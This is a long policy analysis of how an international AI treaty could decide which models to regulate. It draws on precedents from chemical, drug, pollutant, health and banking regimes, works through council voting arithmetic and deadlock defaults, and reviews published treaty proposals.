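Two features would suit an AI treaty. The states listed families of chemicals, which made it harder for a weapons maker to avoid the controls by slightly altering a molecule. An AI treaty would need something similar for modified versions of a listed model. The general ban limits the damage when states are slow to list a chemical. If an AI treaty prohibited certain uses of any model, and used its list only to decide which models to inspect, the prohibition would still cover unlisted models.

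### Drugs: expert advice and a vote of states

Two UN treaties cover most internationally controlled drugs. The Single Convention of 1961 covers drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis, and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers others such as LSD and amphetamines. Under either treaty, a member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process of adding or removing a substance. A WHO expert committee reviews the evidence, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 elected states, decides.

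Under the 1961 treaty, the WHO assesses whether a substance has a potential for abuse and ill effects similar to those of drugs already on the schedules, or whether people can convert it into one of those drugs. The test compares new substances with known ones, much like measuring an AI model against a reference model. The Commission can accept or reject the WHO's recommendation but can't list a substance under the 1961 treaty without one.

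A decision under the 1961 treaty needs a simple majority of those voting for or against. Under the 1971 treaty, it needs two-thirds of all the Commission's members, or 36 votes, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against.

The treaties also differ on what a reluctant state can do. A decision under the 1961 treaty binds each party when it receives notice, with no opt-out. A party has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but must accept the result. Under the 1971 treaty, a party can declare within 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls that come with a new listing. It must still apply a minimum set, including licences for manufacture and trade. The higher voting requirement and the partial opt-out give a state more protection under the later treaty.

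#### The cannabis vote

The Commission's closest well-known vote was on cannabis. The 1961 treaty had placed cannabis in both Schedule I, which carries the standard controls, and Schedule IV, for drugs considered especially harmful and of little medical value. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing it from Schedule IV but keeping it in Schedule I. The WHO's experts accepted that cannabis could cause harm and dependence but also found evidence of medical uses.

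The Commission postponed its vote in March 2019 and again in March 2020, while governments asked for more time to study the recommendations. On 2 December 2020, more than 22 months after receiving the advice, it voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV. If one of the 27 had voted against, the resulting tie would have left cannabis in the schedule. Under the 1971 treaty, the change would have needed 36 votes.

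On the same day, the Commission rejected another WHO recommendation, which only six states supported. It would have clarified that preparations consisting mainly of cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis, are not under international control if they contain almost no THC, the main intoxicant. The experts' advice determined what the Commission could vote on but had much less influence on how states voted.

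The process can be much quicker. The WHO's experts reviewed carfentanil, an extremely potent synthetic opioid, in November 2017, and the Commission listed it in March 2018. Cannabis went through the same procedure under the same voting rule, but it took longer, mainly because governments disagreed more about it. Most agreed that carfentanil was deadly, while their policies on cannabis had been diverging for years.

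In an emergency, the 1961 treaty also lets the Commission ask all parties to apply the Schedule I controls provisionally to a new substance while the WHO is still assessing it. An AI treaty could do the same for a model whose test results are alarming but incomplete. The Commission must still vote to impose the controls, however, so the measure allows action before the evidence is complete but doesn't resolve disagreements between states.

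### Persistent pollutants: three reviews and a right to refuse

The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, restricts chemicals that last for years in the environment, build up in living things and travel long distances. Any party can propose a chemical. A review committee of 31 experts nominated by governments first applies screening criteria, then assesses the risk in detail, and finally considers possible controls and their costs. The committee tries to reach consensus but can recommend a listing by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

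The screening stage combines numbers with judgement, much as a hybrid trigger does. A chemical counts as persistent if, for instance, half of it remains after two months in water or six months in soil. It counts as building up in living things if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. For both properties, the committee can also accept other evidence if a chemical doesn't meet the numerical threshold.

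PFOA, a chemical used in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, needed that second route. It doesn't reach the figure of 5,000 in fish, which can get rid of it through their gills, but it builds up in people and other air-breathing animals. The committee accepted this evidence. A test based only on the fish figure would have missed PFOA, just as a compute threshold can miss a specialised model.

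The Conference of the Parties, which normally meets every two years, makes the final decision. It seeks consensus but, if that fails, can adopt a listing by a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting. If the expert committee sets aside a party's proposal twice, the party can ask the Conference to revive it.

The European Union proposed PFOA in 2015, and the committee worked on it at its yearly meetings until 2018. The Conference listed it in May 2019, about four years after the proposal, with temporary exemptions for some uses. The listing took effect for most parties on 3 December 2020, about five and a half years after the proposal. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, took 11 years from proposal to listing. For much of that time, the experts couldn't agree on whether the chemicals met the standard for global action.

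A state can avoid a new listing by notifying the treaty's depositary within a year that it doesn't accept it. It can also declare, when it joins the convention, that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing separately. India made this declaration. In October 2020 its cabinet approved ratifying seven listed chemicals, some of which the Conference had added in 2009. India had been outside the controls on the 2009 chemicals for 11 years without breaking the treaty.

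The opt-outs make it easier for the Conference to agree, since a government that dislikes a listing doesn't have to fight it. They work tolerably well for pollutants because each country that stops production reduces the total. They would work badly for an AI model because a developer could release the model's weights in a state that declined to apply the rules, and people everywhere could download them.

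### Health emergencies: one official decides

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. Governments must tell the WHO about a possible emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

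The Director-General must consult an emergency committee of outside experts and consider the scientific evidence, the risk of spread and information from the affected country. But under Article 12, the Director-General alone makes the final decision. States don't vote, and the country where the outbreak began can present its views but can't veto a declaration.

The 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, tested this power. Britain reported a case to the WHO in early May, and the disease soon spread through countries where it was normally rare. The emergency committee met on 23 June and advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, its members still disagreed. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said afterwards that nine had opposed a declaration and six had supported one.

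The Director-General declared an emergency on 23 July anyway, two days after the meeting and about 11 weeks after Britain's first report. It was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. A rule requiring a majority of the experts would have prevented the declaration that day.

States accept giving one person this much power partly because a declaration has limited consequences. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, on matters such as vaccination or travel, but the regulations define these as non-binding advice. A government that disagrees can ignore them, so it doesn't need to opt out. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Tedros ended the mpox emergency in May 2023.

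An AI body could copy this for warnings by letting a single official announce, without a vote, that a model appeared dangerous and recommend that states restrict it. States would be much less likely to let one person impose binding duties on their leading companies.

### The five arrangements compared

The times below run from different starting points, because the procedures start in different ways.

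| | Initial test | Who proposes | Who decides, and how | Opt-out for states | One real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important banks | A score of at least 130, plus judgement | The score selects banks; supervisors propose changes | FSB and national authorities; the FSB acts by consensus | Not needed, because the list isn't legally binding | Bank of Communications: 11 months from data to listing, two years to extra capital |
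| Chemical weapons | Past use as a weapon or high risk, with little peaceful use | Any member state | All members by silence; after an objection, the Conference by consensus or two-thirds | None | Novichoks: 13 months from proposal to decision, almost 20 to legal effect |
| Drugs (1961 treaty) | Abuse and harm similar to listed drugs | A member state or the WHO | 53 states, by simple majority of votes cast | None, but a party can request a review | Cannabis: 22 months from WHO advice to vote |
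| Persistent pollutants | Persistence, build-up, long-range travel and harm | Any party | The Conference, by consensus or three-quarters | Refuse within a year, or require separate ratification | PFOA: about four years to a decision, five and a half to legal effect |
| Health emergencies | An extraordinary event with a risk of international spread | States report outbreaks; the Director-General convenes experts | The Director-General alone | Not needed, because recommendations aren't binding | Mpox: 11 weeks from first report to declaration |

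The quickest decision, on mpox, came from the procedure that requires the least of states. It needed no negotiation with governments, and they did not have to comply with it. The Novichok listing took longer but bound every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Russia.

State consent accounts for only part of the delay. Most of the four years spent on PFOA went to expert review, even though states could refuse the result. With cannabis, states took another 22 months after the experts had finished. An AI treaty that required both a long expert assessment and a political vote could be delayed by both.

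Experts have the most reliable influence over the bank list, because governments agreed on the formula before they knew which banks it would select in later years. The yearly decision needs little negotiation. In the other four procedures, experts advise on individual cases, and someone else can disregard their advice. Tedros disregarded it to act sooner than most of his experts wanted, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs disregarded it to leave existing controls in place. For AI, this favours negotiating a formula in advance and keeping case-by-case decisions for exceptions, although no capability score is yet as dependable as a bank's accounts.

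The procedures also differ in how an item leaves the list. A bank leaves when its score falls, unless supervisors intervene, and health recommendations lapse unless the Director-General renews them. A scheduled drug or chemical stays in place until enough states agree to move it, which is why 25 votes nearly kept cannabis in Schedule IV. This works better for a nerve agent, which will be as poisonous in 20 years as it is today, than for an AI model listed because it was among the most advanced of its time.

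Five cases can only suggest a pattern, and several of these were unusually contentious, so an average listing would probably be quicker. A larger problem with the comparison is that banks and chemicals change more slowly than AI models. The same 29 banks have been on the list since 2023, and PFOA did not change between the EU's proposal and the Conference's decision to list it. At the growth rate Erben and colleagues found, the training compute of notable AI models would rise 16- to 25-fold in the two years it took to apply the new capital requirement to Bank of Communications, and 256- to 625-fold in the four years it took to list PFOA.

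## Who would decide under an AI treaty, and what happens when states disagree

A treaty with a hybrid trigger would have to say who sets the compute threshold, who exempts models above it, who designates models below it, and who revises the criteria as the technology changes. Negotiators could give each decision to a permanent secretariat, a panel of experts, a council of states that votes, or a council that acts only by consensus. They would also have to choose a deadlock default, which is the legal status a model keeps when the deciding body can't agree. On a council of many states, this default can determine the status of more models than votes do.

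### Four decisions and four possible deciders

| Decision | Secretariat | Expert panel | Council vote | Consensus of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the compute figure | Has the data but no mandate to choose how much risk to accept | Can estimate what models at each figure can do | Could outvote the leading AI states, which might then leave | Slow, but states need it only once, when they sign |
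| Exempting a model above it | Quick and consistent if it applies published tests | Best able to judge technical evidence | Invites states to trade favours | One rival state can refuse every exemption |
| Designating a model below it | Can act within days, but states may reject its authority | Can assess unusual models if it has access to them | Has political authority, but a minority can block it | The developer's home state can block it |
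| Revising the criteria | Knows which rules cause trouble, but might expand its own powers | Knows which tests are out of date | Can keep up with the technology | Any state that gains from an old test can keep it |

States will probably insist on consensus for the first compute figure, because no state has to join a treaty whose figure it dislikes. The other three decisions will be made repeatedly, so a slow procedure would do more damage in those cases.

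An expert panel is well suited to deciding exemptions because each one depends on technical evidence about a single model. On a council of states, a state might vote to exempt another country's model in return for a trade concession. Experts aren't free of national loyalties either, especially if governments nominate them, but favouritism is easier to spot if the panel publishes its reasons.

Designation is harder to leave to experts. It imposes duties on a developer that had reason to think it was exempt, and the developer's government will want a say. It is also urgent, because the evidence usually emerges just before or after the model's release. A sensible division would let the secretariat act first and the council review its decision.

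Revising the criteria can have political consequences, because replacing one benchmark with another could bring one country's models under the treaty and remove another's. Experts could draft the changes and the council could adopt them by vote. States are more likely to vote on the merits before anyone knows which models the new criteria will cover.

### When neither side has enough votes

Suppose that 15 states sit on the council and that designating a model takes a two-thirds majority, or 10 votes. Each state has a 60 per cent chance of wanting a particular model covered and makes up its mind independently of the others. On average nine states will want the model covered, which is one too few. The chance of getting at least 10 is:

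P(10 or more) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15 − k), for k = 10 to 15

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k states out of 15. The six terms are 18.6, 12.7, 6.3, 2.2, 0.5 and 0.05 per cent, so the designation passes about 40 per cent of the time.

If the treaty instead presumes that the same model is covered, and an exemption takes 10 votes, the exemption passes only when five states or fewer want the model covered. That happens 3.4 per cent of the time, so the model stays covered about 97 per cent of the time, even though the states' views have not changed.

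| States that want the model covered | Chance | Result if the model starts uncovered | Result if the model starts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 40.3% | Covered | Covered |
| 6 to 9 | 56.3% | Not covered | Covered |
| 0 to 5 | 3.4% | Not covered | Not covered |

In the middle row neither side has 10 votes, so the default determines the result. This happens in more than half of all cases.

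A compute presumption sets the default for whether a model is covered. If the treaty's figure were 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would start uncovered and have a 40 per cent chance of being designated, while one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 would start covered and have a 97 per cent chance of staying so. Under a single regulator such as the European Commission, the default determines who has to prove the case, but an official can still decide it either way. On a council that needs a large majority, the default can stand because too few members vote to change it. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 would therefore also help determine who wins most later disputes.

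The default has more influence when the voting rule demands more agreement.

| Votes needed, out of 15 | Chance of coverage if the model starts uncovered | Chance of coverage if the model starts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 79% | 79% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 40% | 97% |
| 12 (four-fifths) | 9% | 99.8% |
| 15 (consensus) | 0.05% | Over 99.99% |

With a simple majority and no abstentions, one side always wins, so it makes no difference which default applies when states fail to decide. Under consensus, the default determines almost every outcome, so states that want consensus to protect their sovereignty should care a great deal about which default comes with it.

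The better default depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose votes on 20 models end in deadlock and one of the 20 is dangerous. If the duties cost each developer $5 million, covering all 20 costs $100 million, nearly all of it spent on harmless models. That is worth paying if the duties have more than a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. But if coverage meant a ban instead of testing and reporting, each harmless model banned by mistake could cost billions, and covering every disputed model would be much harder to justify.

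### States that vote together

Real governments don't decide independently. Suppose six of the 15 states always oppose designating models from one country, perhaps because they host its data centres or depend on it for defence. The other nine votes are too few to designate a model, so the chance of designation falls from 40 per cent to zero.

If the model starts covered, the same six states need four more votes to exempt it. If each of the other nine has a 40 per cent chance of wanting the exemption, the six get those votes about 52 per cent of the time, and the model stays covered the other 48 per cent. The presumption still helps, but much less than it did when every state decided for itself.

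A blocking group can also abuse a rule that covers models by default. Six states that resent a foreign developer could vote against every exemption it requests, so its harmless models would stay covered. The exemption procedure therefore needs an alternative to the council vote, such as a right to exemption for any model that passes a fixed set of tests.

States may also vote together because they have read the same evidence. Suppose the six still vote as a bloc but, like each of the other states, are 60 per cent likely to want a given model covered. Designation then passes 54 per cent of the time, and a model presumed covered stays covered 79 per cent of the time. The gap between the two defaults shrinks from 56 percentage points to 25 because lopsided votes become more common. If all 15 states always agreed, the default would make no difference. Shared evidence could therefore prevent deadlock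 as much as changing the voting rule would, provided states trust it.

### Reverse consensus

Under reverse consensus, a decision stands unless every state agrees to overturn it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used this rule since 1995 for rulings in trade disputes. Its members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. Before 1995, the losing country alone could block a report.

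Under an AI treaty, the secretariat could designate a model, and the council could cancel the designation only by consensus. In the example, all 15 states would want to cancel it about once in a million cases, so the rule would end the deadlock by giving the secretariat nearly all the power. Even if the secretariat made an obvious mistake and each state had a 90 per cent chance of wanting to cancel the designation, it would still survive 79 per cent of the time, because a single state could keep it in force. That state might be home to a competing developer.

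Letting 10 votes cancel a designation would work better. An obviously mistaken designation would stand only about 0.2 per cent of the time, while the original model, which 60 per cent of states on average want covered, would stay covered in 97 per cent of cases. The arithmetic is the same as for a presumption of coverage, except that the secretariat's decision creates the presumption instead of a FLOP count.

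The WTO also shows how deadlock can move to appointments. Appointing members of its appeals body still required ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear a case. A country that lost a dispute could then appeal to a body that couldn't rule. An AI treaty that gave its secretariat strong powers would need a rule for filling the top post when states couldn't agree, such as keeping the current head in office or letting a deputy take over.

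### Provisional designation, time limits and recusal

A secretariat could also designate a model provisionally. The developer's duties would begin at once, and a council would vote some weeks later. This resembles the temporary controls available under the 1961 drug treaty, but it wouldn't need an initial vote. States would be more willing to accept an official's decision if they knew it was temporary.

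Whether a provisional designation survives again depends on the default. It survives 40 per cent of the time if it lapses after 60 days unless 10 states confirm it, and 97 per cent of the time if it continues unless 10 states cancel it. Under the first rule, a treaty would gain 60 days of protection and then face the original deadlock.

Time limits have the same weakness. Without a limit, delay benefits a developer whose model isn't covered until states decide and harms one waiting for an exemption. A 30-day limit stops either side from winning by stalling, but the treaty still has to specify what happens if states haven't decided by then. It could send the case to an expert panel for a final decision. States would then have a reason to settle in time if none of them could be sure how the panel would rule.

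Recusal would bar the developer's home state from voting on its own company's model, but it would not change the chance of designation in this example. Suppose the home state always opposes coverage and each of the other 14 states has a 60 per cent chance of supporting it. Designation then needs 10 of those 14 votes, and the chance of getting them is 28 per cent. If the home state sits out, two-thirds of 14 rounds up to 10, so the chance is still 28 per cent. Lowering the requirement to nine votes would raise it to 49 per cent.

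Recusing the home state doesn't break up a blocking group either, because its five allies still leave at most nine votes for designation. A rule that recuses the home state but not the states whose companies compete with the developer removes only one of the biased votes. The home state can also be hard to identify when a company has its headquarters in one country, trains its model in a second and has its owners in a third.

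### What the treaty proposals provide

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would limit further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23 FLOP.

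An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body under the Council, headed by a Director-General, would do the daily work, and either country could veto that body's decisions.

| Decision | Who takes it | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute figures | The technical body, or the Director-General alone for 30 days in an emergency | The old figures stay or return |
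| Allowing a run above 10^24 | The technical body, for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology | The run stays banned |
| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve in writing | The run can't start |
| Covering a single model below 10^22 | The article on training has no procedure for this | The developer needs no approval |
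| Amending the treaty | The Executive Council | The treaty stays as it is |

By default, a run above 10^22 therefore cannot start until both countries approve it. If each has a 60 per cent chance of wanting a run stopped, the chance that both will approve it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The default is less strict once training has begun. The technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities, but either council member can veto its decisions, so the developer's own government could apparently cancel the pause.

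Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a change, it would pass 36 per cent of the time with two members and about 8 per cent of the time with five, which the draft allows for. The drawback is that the other parties have no vote on amendments that bind them. They can only make recommendations, which the council can ignore.

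The 30-day emergency power is the draft's version of provisional designation, but it applies to a threshold rather than a single model. The Director-General could lower the threshold after an alarming test, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The article doesn't address whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on day 31. The council could renew the Director-General's four-year term once, so a Director-General who wanted a second term would have a reason to avoid offending either country.

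Recusal would not work on a council of two, because it would leave one rival to judge the other. The draft instead requires the whole council's consent for surprise inspections of suspected sites, which, as written, would let the United States or China refuse an inspection of its own facilities. Each country could still rely on its own intelligence, and any party with credible evidence of a serious violation could, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes. The draft therefore leaves states to act alone when the council deadlocks over the most dangerous cases, which is much more dangerous than covering a harmless model by mistake.

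*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of judging models. To be certified, a country would have to license frontier models above a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Other countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

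Trager and colleagues write that the figure would have to change as algorithms improve, but they don't say there who would change it. They propose giving the leading AI states a larger role on the board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for states with advanced nuclear technology, but their governance chapter includes no voting rule. Each national regulator would presumably decide exemptions and designations, so two certified countries could treat the same model differently.

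Punishing a country that breaks a treaty usually takes joint action, and each government hopes that another will bear the cost. If every member had to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified, the restrictions would apply by default, and states would need joint action to avoid them. The weakness is that one major market could leave and prompt many others to follow.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published by the campaign group ControlAI, also relies on national regulators, which it wants independent of politicians. ControlAI's brief for governments would apply the strict rules to companies whose models are above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". That wording leaves unclear whether a model has to exceed both or only one, and who would resolve a disagreement between two regulators. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier paper from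 the same group, combined a global cap on training compute with safety evaluations that developers would have to pass. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also uses a compute threshold as the trigger for a treaty.

Governments are far from adopting any of these plans. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and in Shenzhen they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI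 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their next meeting was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Evidence that governments can't show each other

A council needs evidence to vote sensibly on a model's capabilities, but the most important evidence is the hardest to share. A report showing how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help someone else plan one. Detailed results can also reveal a company's methods or show a rival government how far ahead the developer is. The problem is smaller for open models, which any government can download and test, than for unreleased ones.

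The United States and China already face a version of this difficulty with their AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo explains that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects the channel to last only if it protects sensitive information. Deciding when to notify each other is far easier than deciding whose model to regulate.

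Governments can share test methods more easily than results. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each country could then run the same tests at home and announce only whether a model scored above or below an agreed threshold. But a government that wanted to protect its own developer could test the model badly and report that it scored below the threshold.

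Scher and colleagues would instead send inspectors to the training site. Staff of the technical body could examine code and data under supervision, with a log of everything they opened, and inspectors could not take away storage devices. The technical body would also test models itself. It could give other governments a summary of the results, and the Director-General could release details if this might reduce the risk of human extinction.

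The United States and China would get much more than a summary, because the draft also bars the technical body from withholding any information relevant to compliance from them. Other countries would have to trust the two with the most to gain from the outcome. This arrangement may be realistic, but it would make shared evidence less useful for persuading a council of 15.

Trager and colleagues, by contrast, worry that international inspectors would spread the secrets they saw. They would leave inspections of the most advanced companies to national regulators, and the international organisation would check whether those regulators did their job. This protects trade secrets better but makes it easier for governments to shield their own developers, because a country could pass an audit of its procedures and still be lenient with its most important company.

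As a compromise, three institutes could test each disputed model, one from the developer's home state, one from a rival state and one from a neutral country. They would work at the developer's site and report only "above" or "below" the agreed score, and the majority answer would stand. If the home institute always answered "below" and the rival always answered "above", the neutral institute would decide. The scheme would need a neutral country with enough expertise to run the tests and enough independence to resist pressure from both sides.

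### Government laboratories

A treaty also has to cover models that governments build for themselves. The American revenue tests don't cover state laboratories, and in a treaty that gap would be serious, because a government could escape the rules by moving a company's project into a state laboratory. A compute test has no such gap in principle, since it measures the amount of computation regardless of who does it.

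Governments tend to exempt their own security work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, and that the rules for such work are often unpublished. The AI Act also has such an exclusion. Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI, partly because they expect military agreements to take longer.

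MIRI's draft applies to training by governments and by anyone in their territory. Only a treaty with this scope would reassure a rival, but it would require states to let foreign inspectors into their most secret facilities. A treaty limited to civilian AI would be much easier to sign, but it would do nothing about state projects, and each government would have to wonder what the others were training in secret.

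### Licences before training

A treaty that requires permission to start a training run has to rely on compute or forecasts of capability. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a limit based on capability but chose compute because they don't trust the forecasts. Inspectors under their proposal would also check the planned code against a list of approved methods, so that a new technique couldn't produce an unexpectedly capable model within the compute limit.

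A forecast would be a poor basis for an international vote because nobody could prove it wrong until after the training run. If a developer predicted a score of 70 on a dangerous-capability test with a limit of 75, a friendly government could accept the forecast while a rival could call it ten points too low.

The council could avoid much of this argument by approving a run in stages. A developer might get permission to use the first quarter of its planned compute, then submit the partly trained model for testing before it continued. MIRI's draft comes close to this by letting the technical body ask for copies of a model during training. Staged approval would let the council rely partly on test results instead of forecasts, although an ability could still appear late in the run or during the fine-tuning that follows.

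If the council deadlocks at any stage, the default decides the outcome. The project ends if training must stop until the council approves the next step, but the developer can finish if training continues until the council orders a stop. A reasonable arrangement would automatically continue the run when test results stay below a score fixed in advance and stop it when they don't, so that states would vote only on requests to override the result.

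### A fixed line or room for judgement

The simplest treaty would set a single compute threshold, with no exemptions or designations. States would never have to vote on an individual model, so they couldn't deadlock, trade favours or use the vote to hurt a rival's company. They also wouldn't need to share secret test results. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numbers to prevent arguments over wording. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

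A treaty could instead define the dangerous capability directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines artificial general intelligence as AI that reaches "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Governments could argue for years about whether a model fits that description. They could also argue about a FLOP total, particularly over what to count, but that disagreement would be about arithmetic.

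Negotiating a fixed compute threshold would still be political, because each government would push for a figure just above its own companies' largest planned training run. But states would have that argument once, whereas under a system based on judgement they would have it again for every important model.

The main case for discretion is that a fixed figure misses specialised models such as ESM3 and becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a council deadlocked for two years over revising a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the limit would in effect rise ninefold, because developers could then use that much compute to build what would originally have taken 9 × 10^24. This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms, while acknowledging that such restrictions are normally a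 bad idea.

States could instead write the revisions into the treaty, for example by dividing the limit by three every year unless 10 of the 15 voted to stop. The limit would fall from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. The reductions would continue even if the council deadlocked, and the limit would roughly keep pace with the technology. But the estimate that compute needs fall threefold a year could be wrong, and a single invention can reduce them by more. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself.

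The schedule would also reach a practical limit after a little more than four years, when the threshold would fall to 10^22 FLOP. MIRI estimates that 16 H100 chips could do that much training in about a week, and its draft would exempt a group of chips that small from monitoring. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a lower threshold unless they tracked hardware that small businesses and even some individuals own.

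For a first agreement between rivals, a fixed threshold with scheduled revisions is still the better foundation, because it works even when governments distrust each other. It should trigger testing and reporting rather than a ban, so that a harmless model above it faces only a small burden. Discretion is most useful below the threshold, where the secretariat could designate a model that failed an agreed danger test and 10 states could cancel the decision. Six states could then block a cancellation, but they could not stop the secretariat from designating a model. This would give the secretariat more power than it has under any of these proposals, and governments that have yet to agree on when to report an accident are unlikely to grant that power soon.
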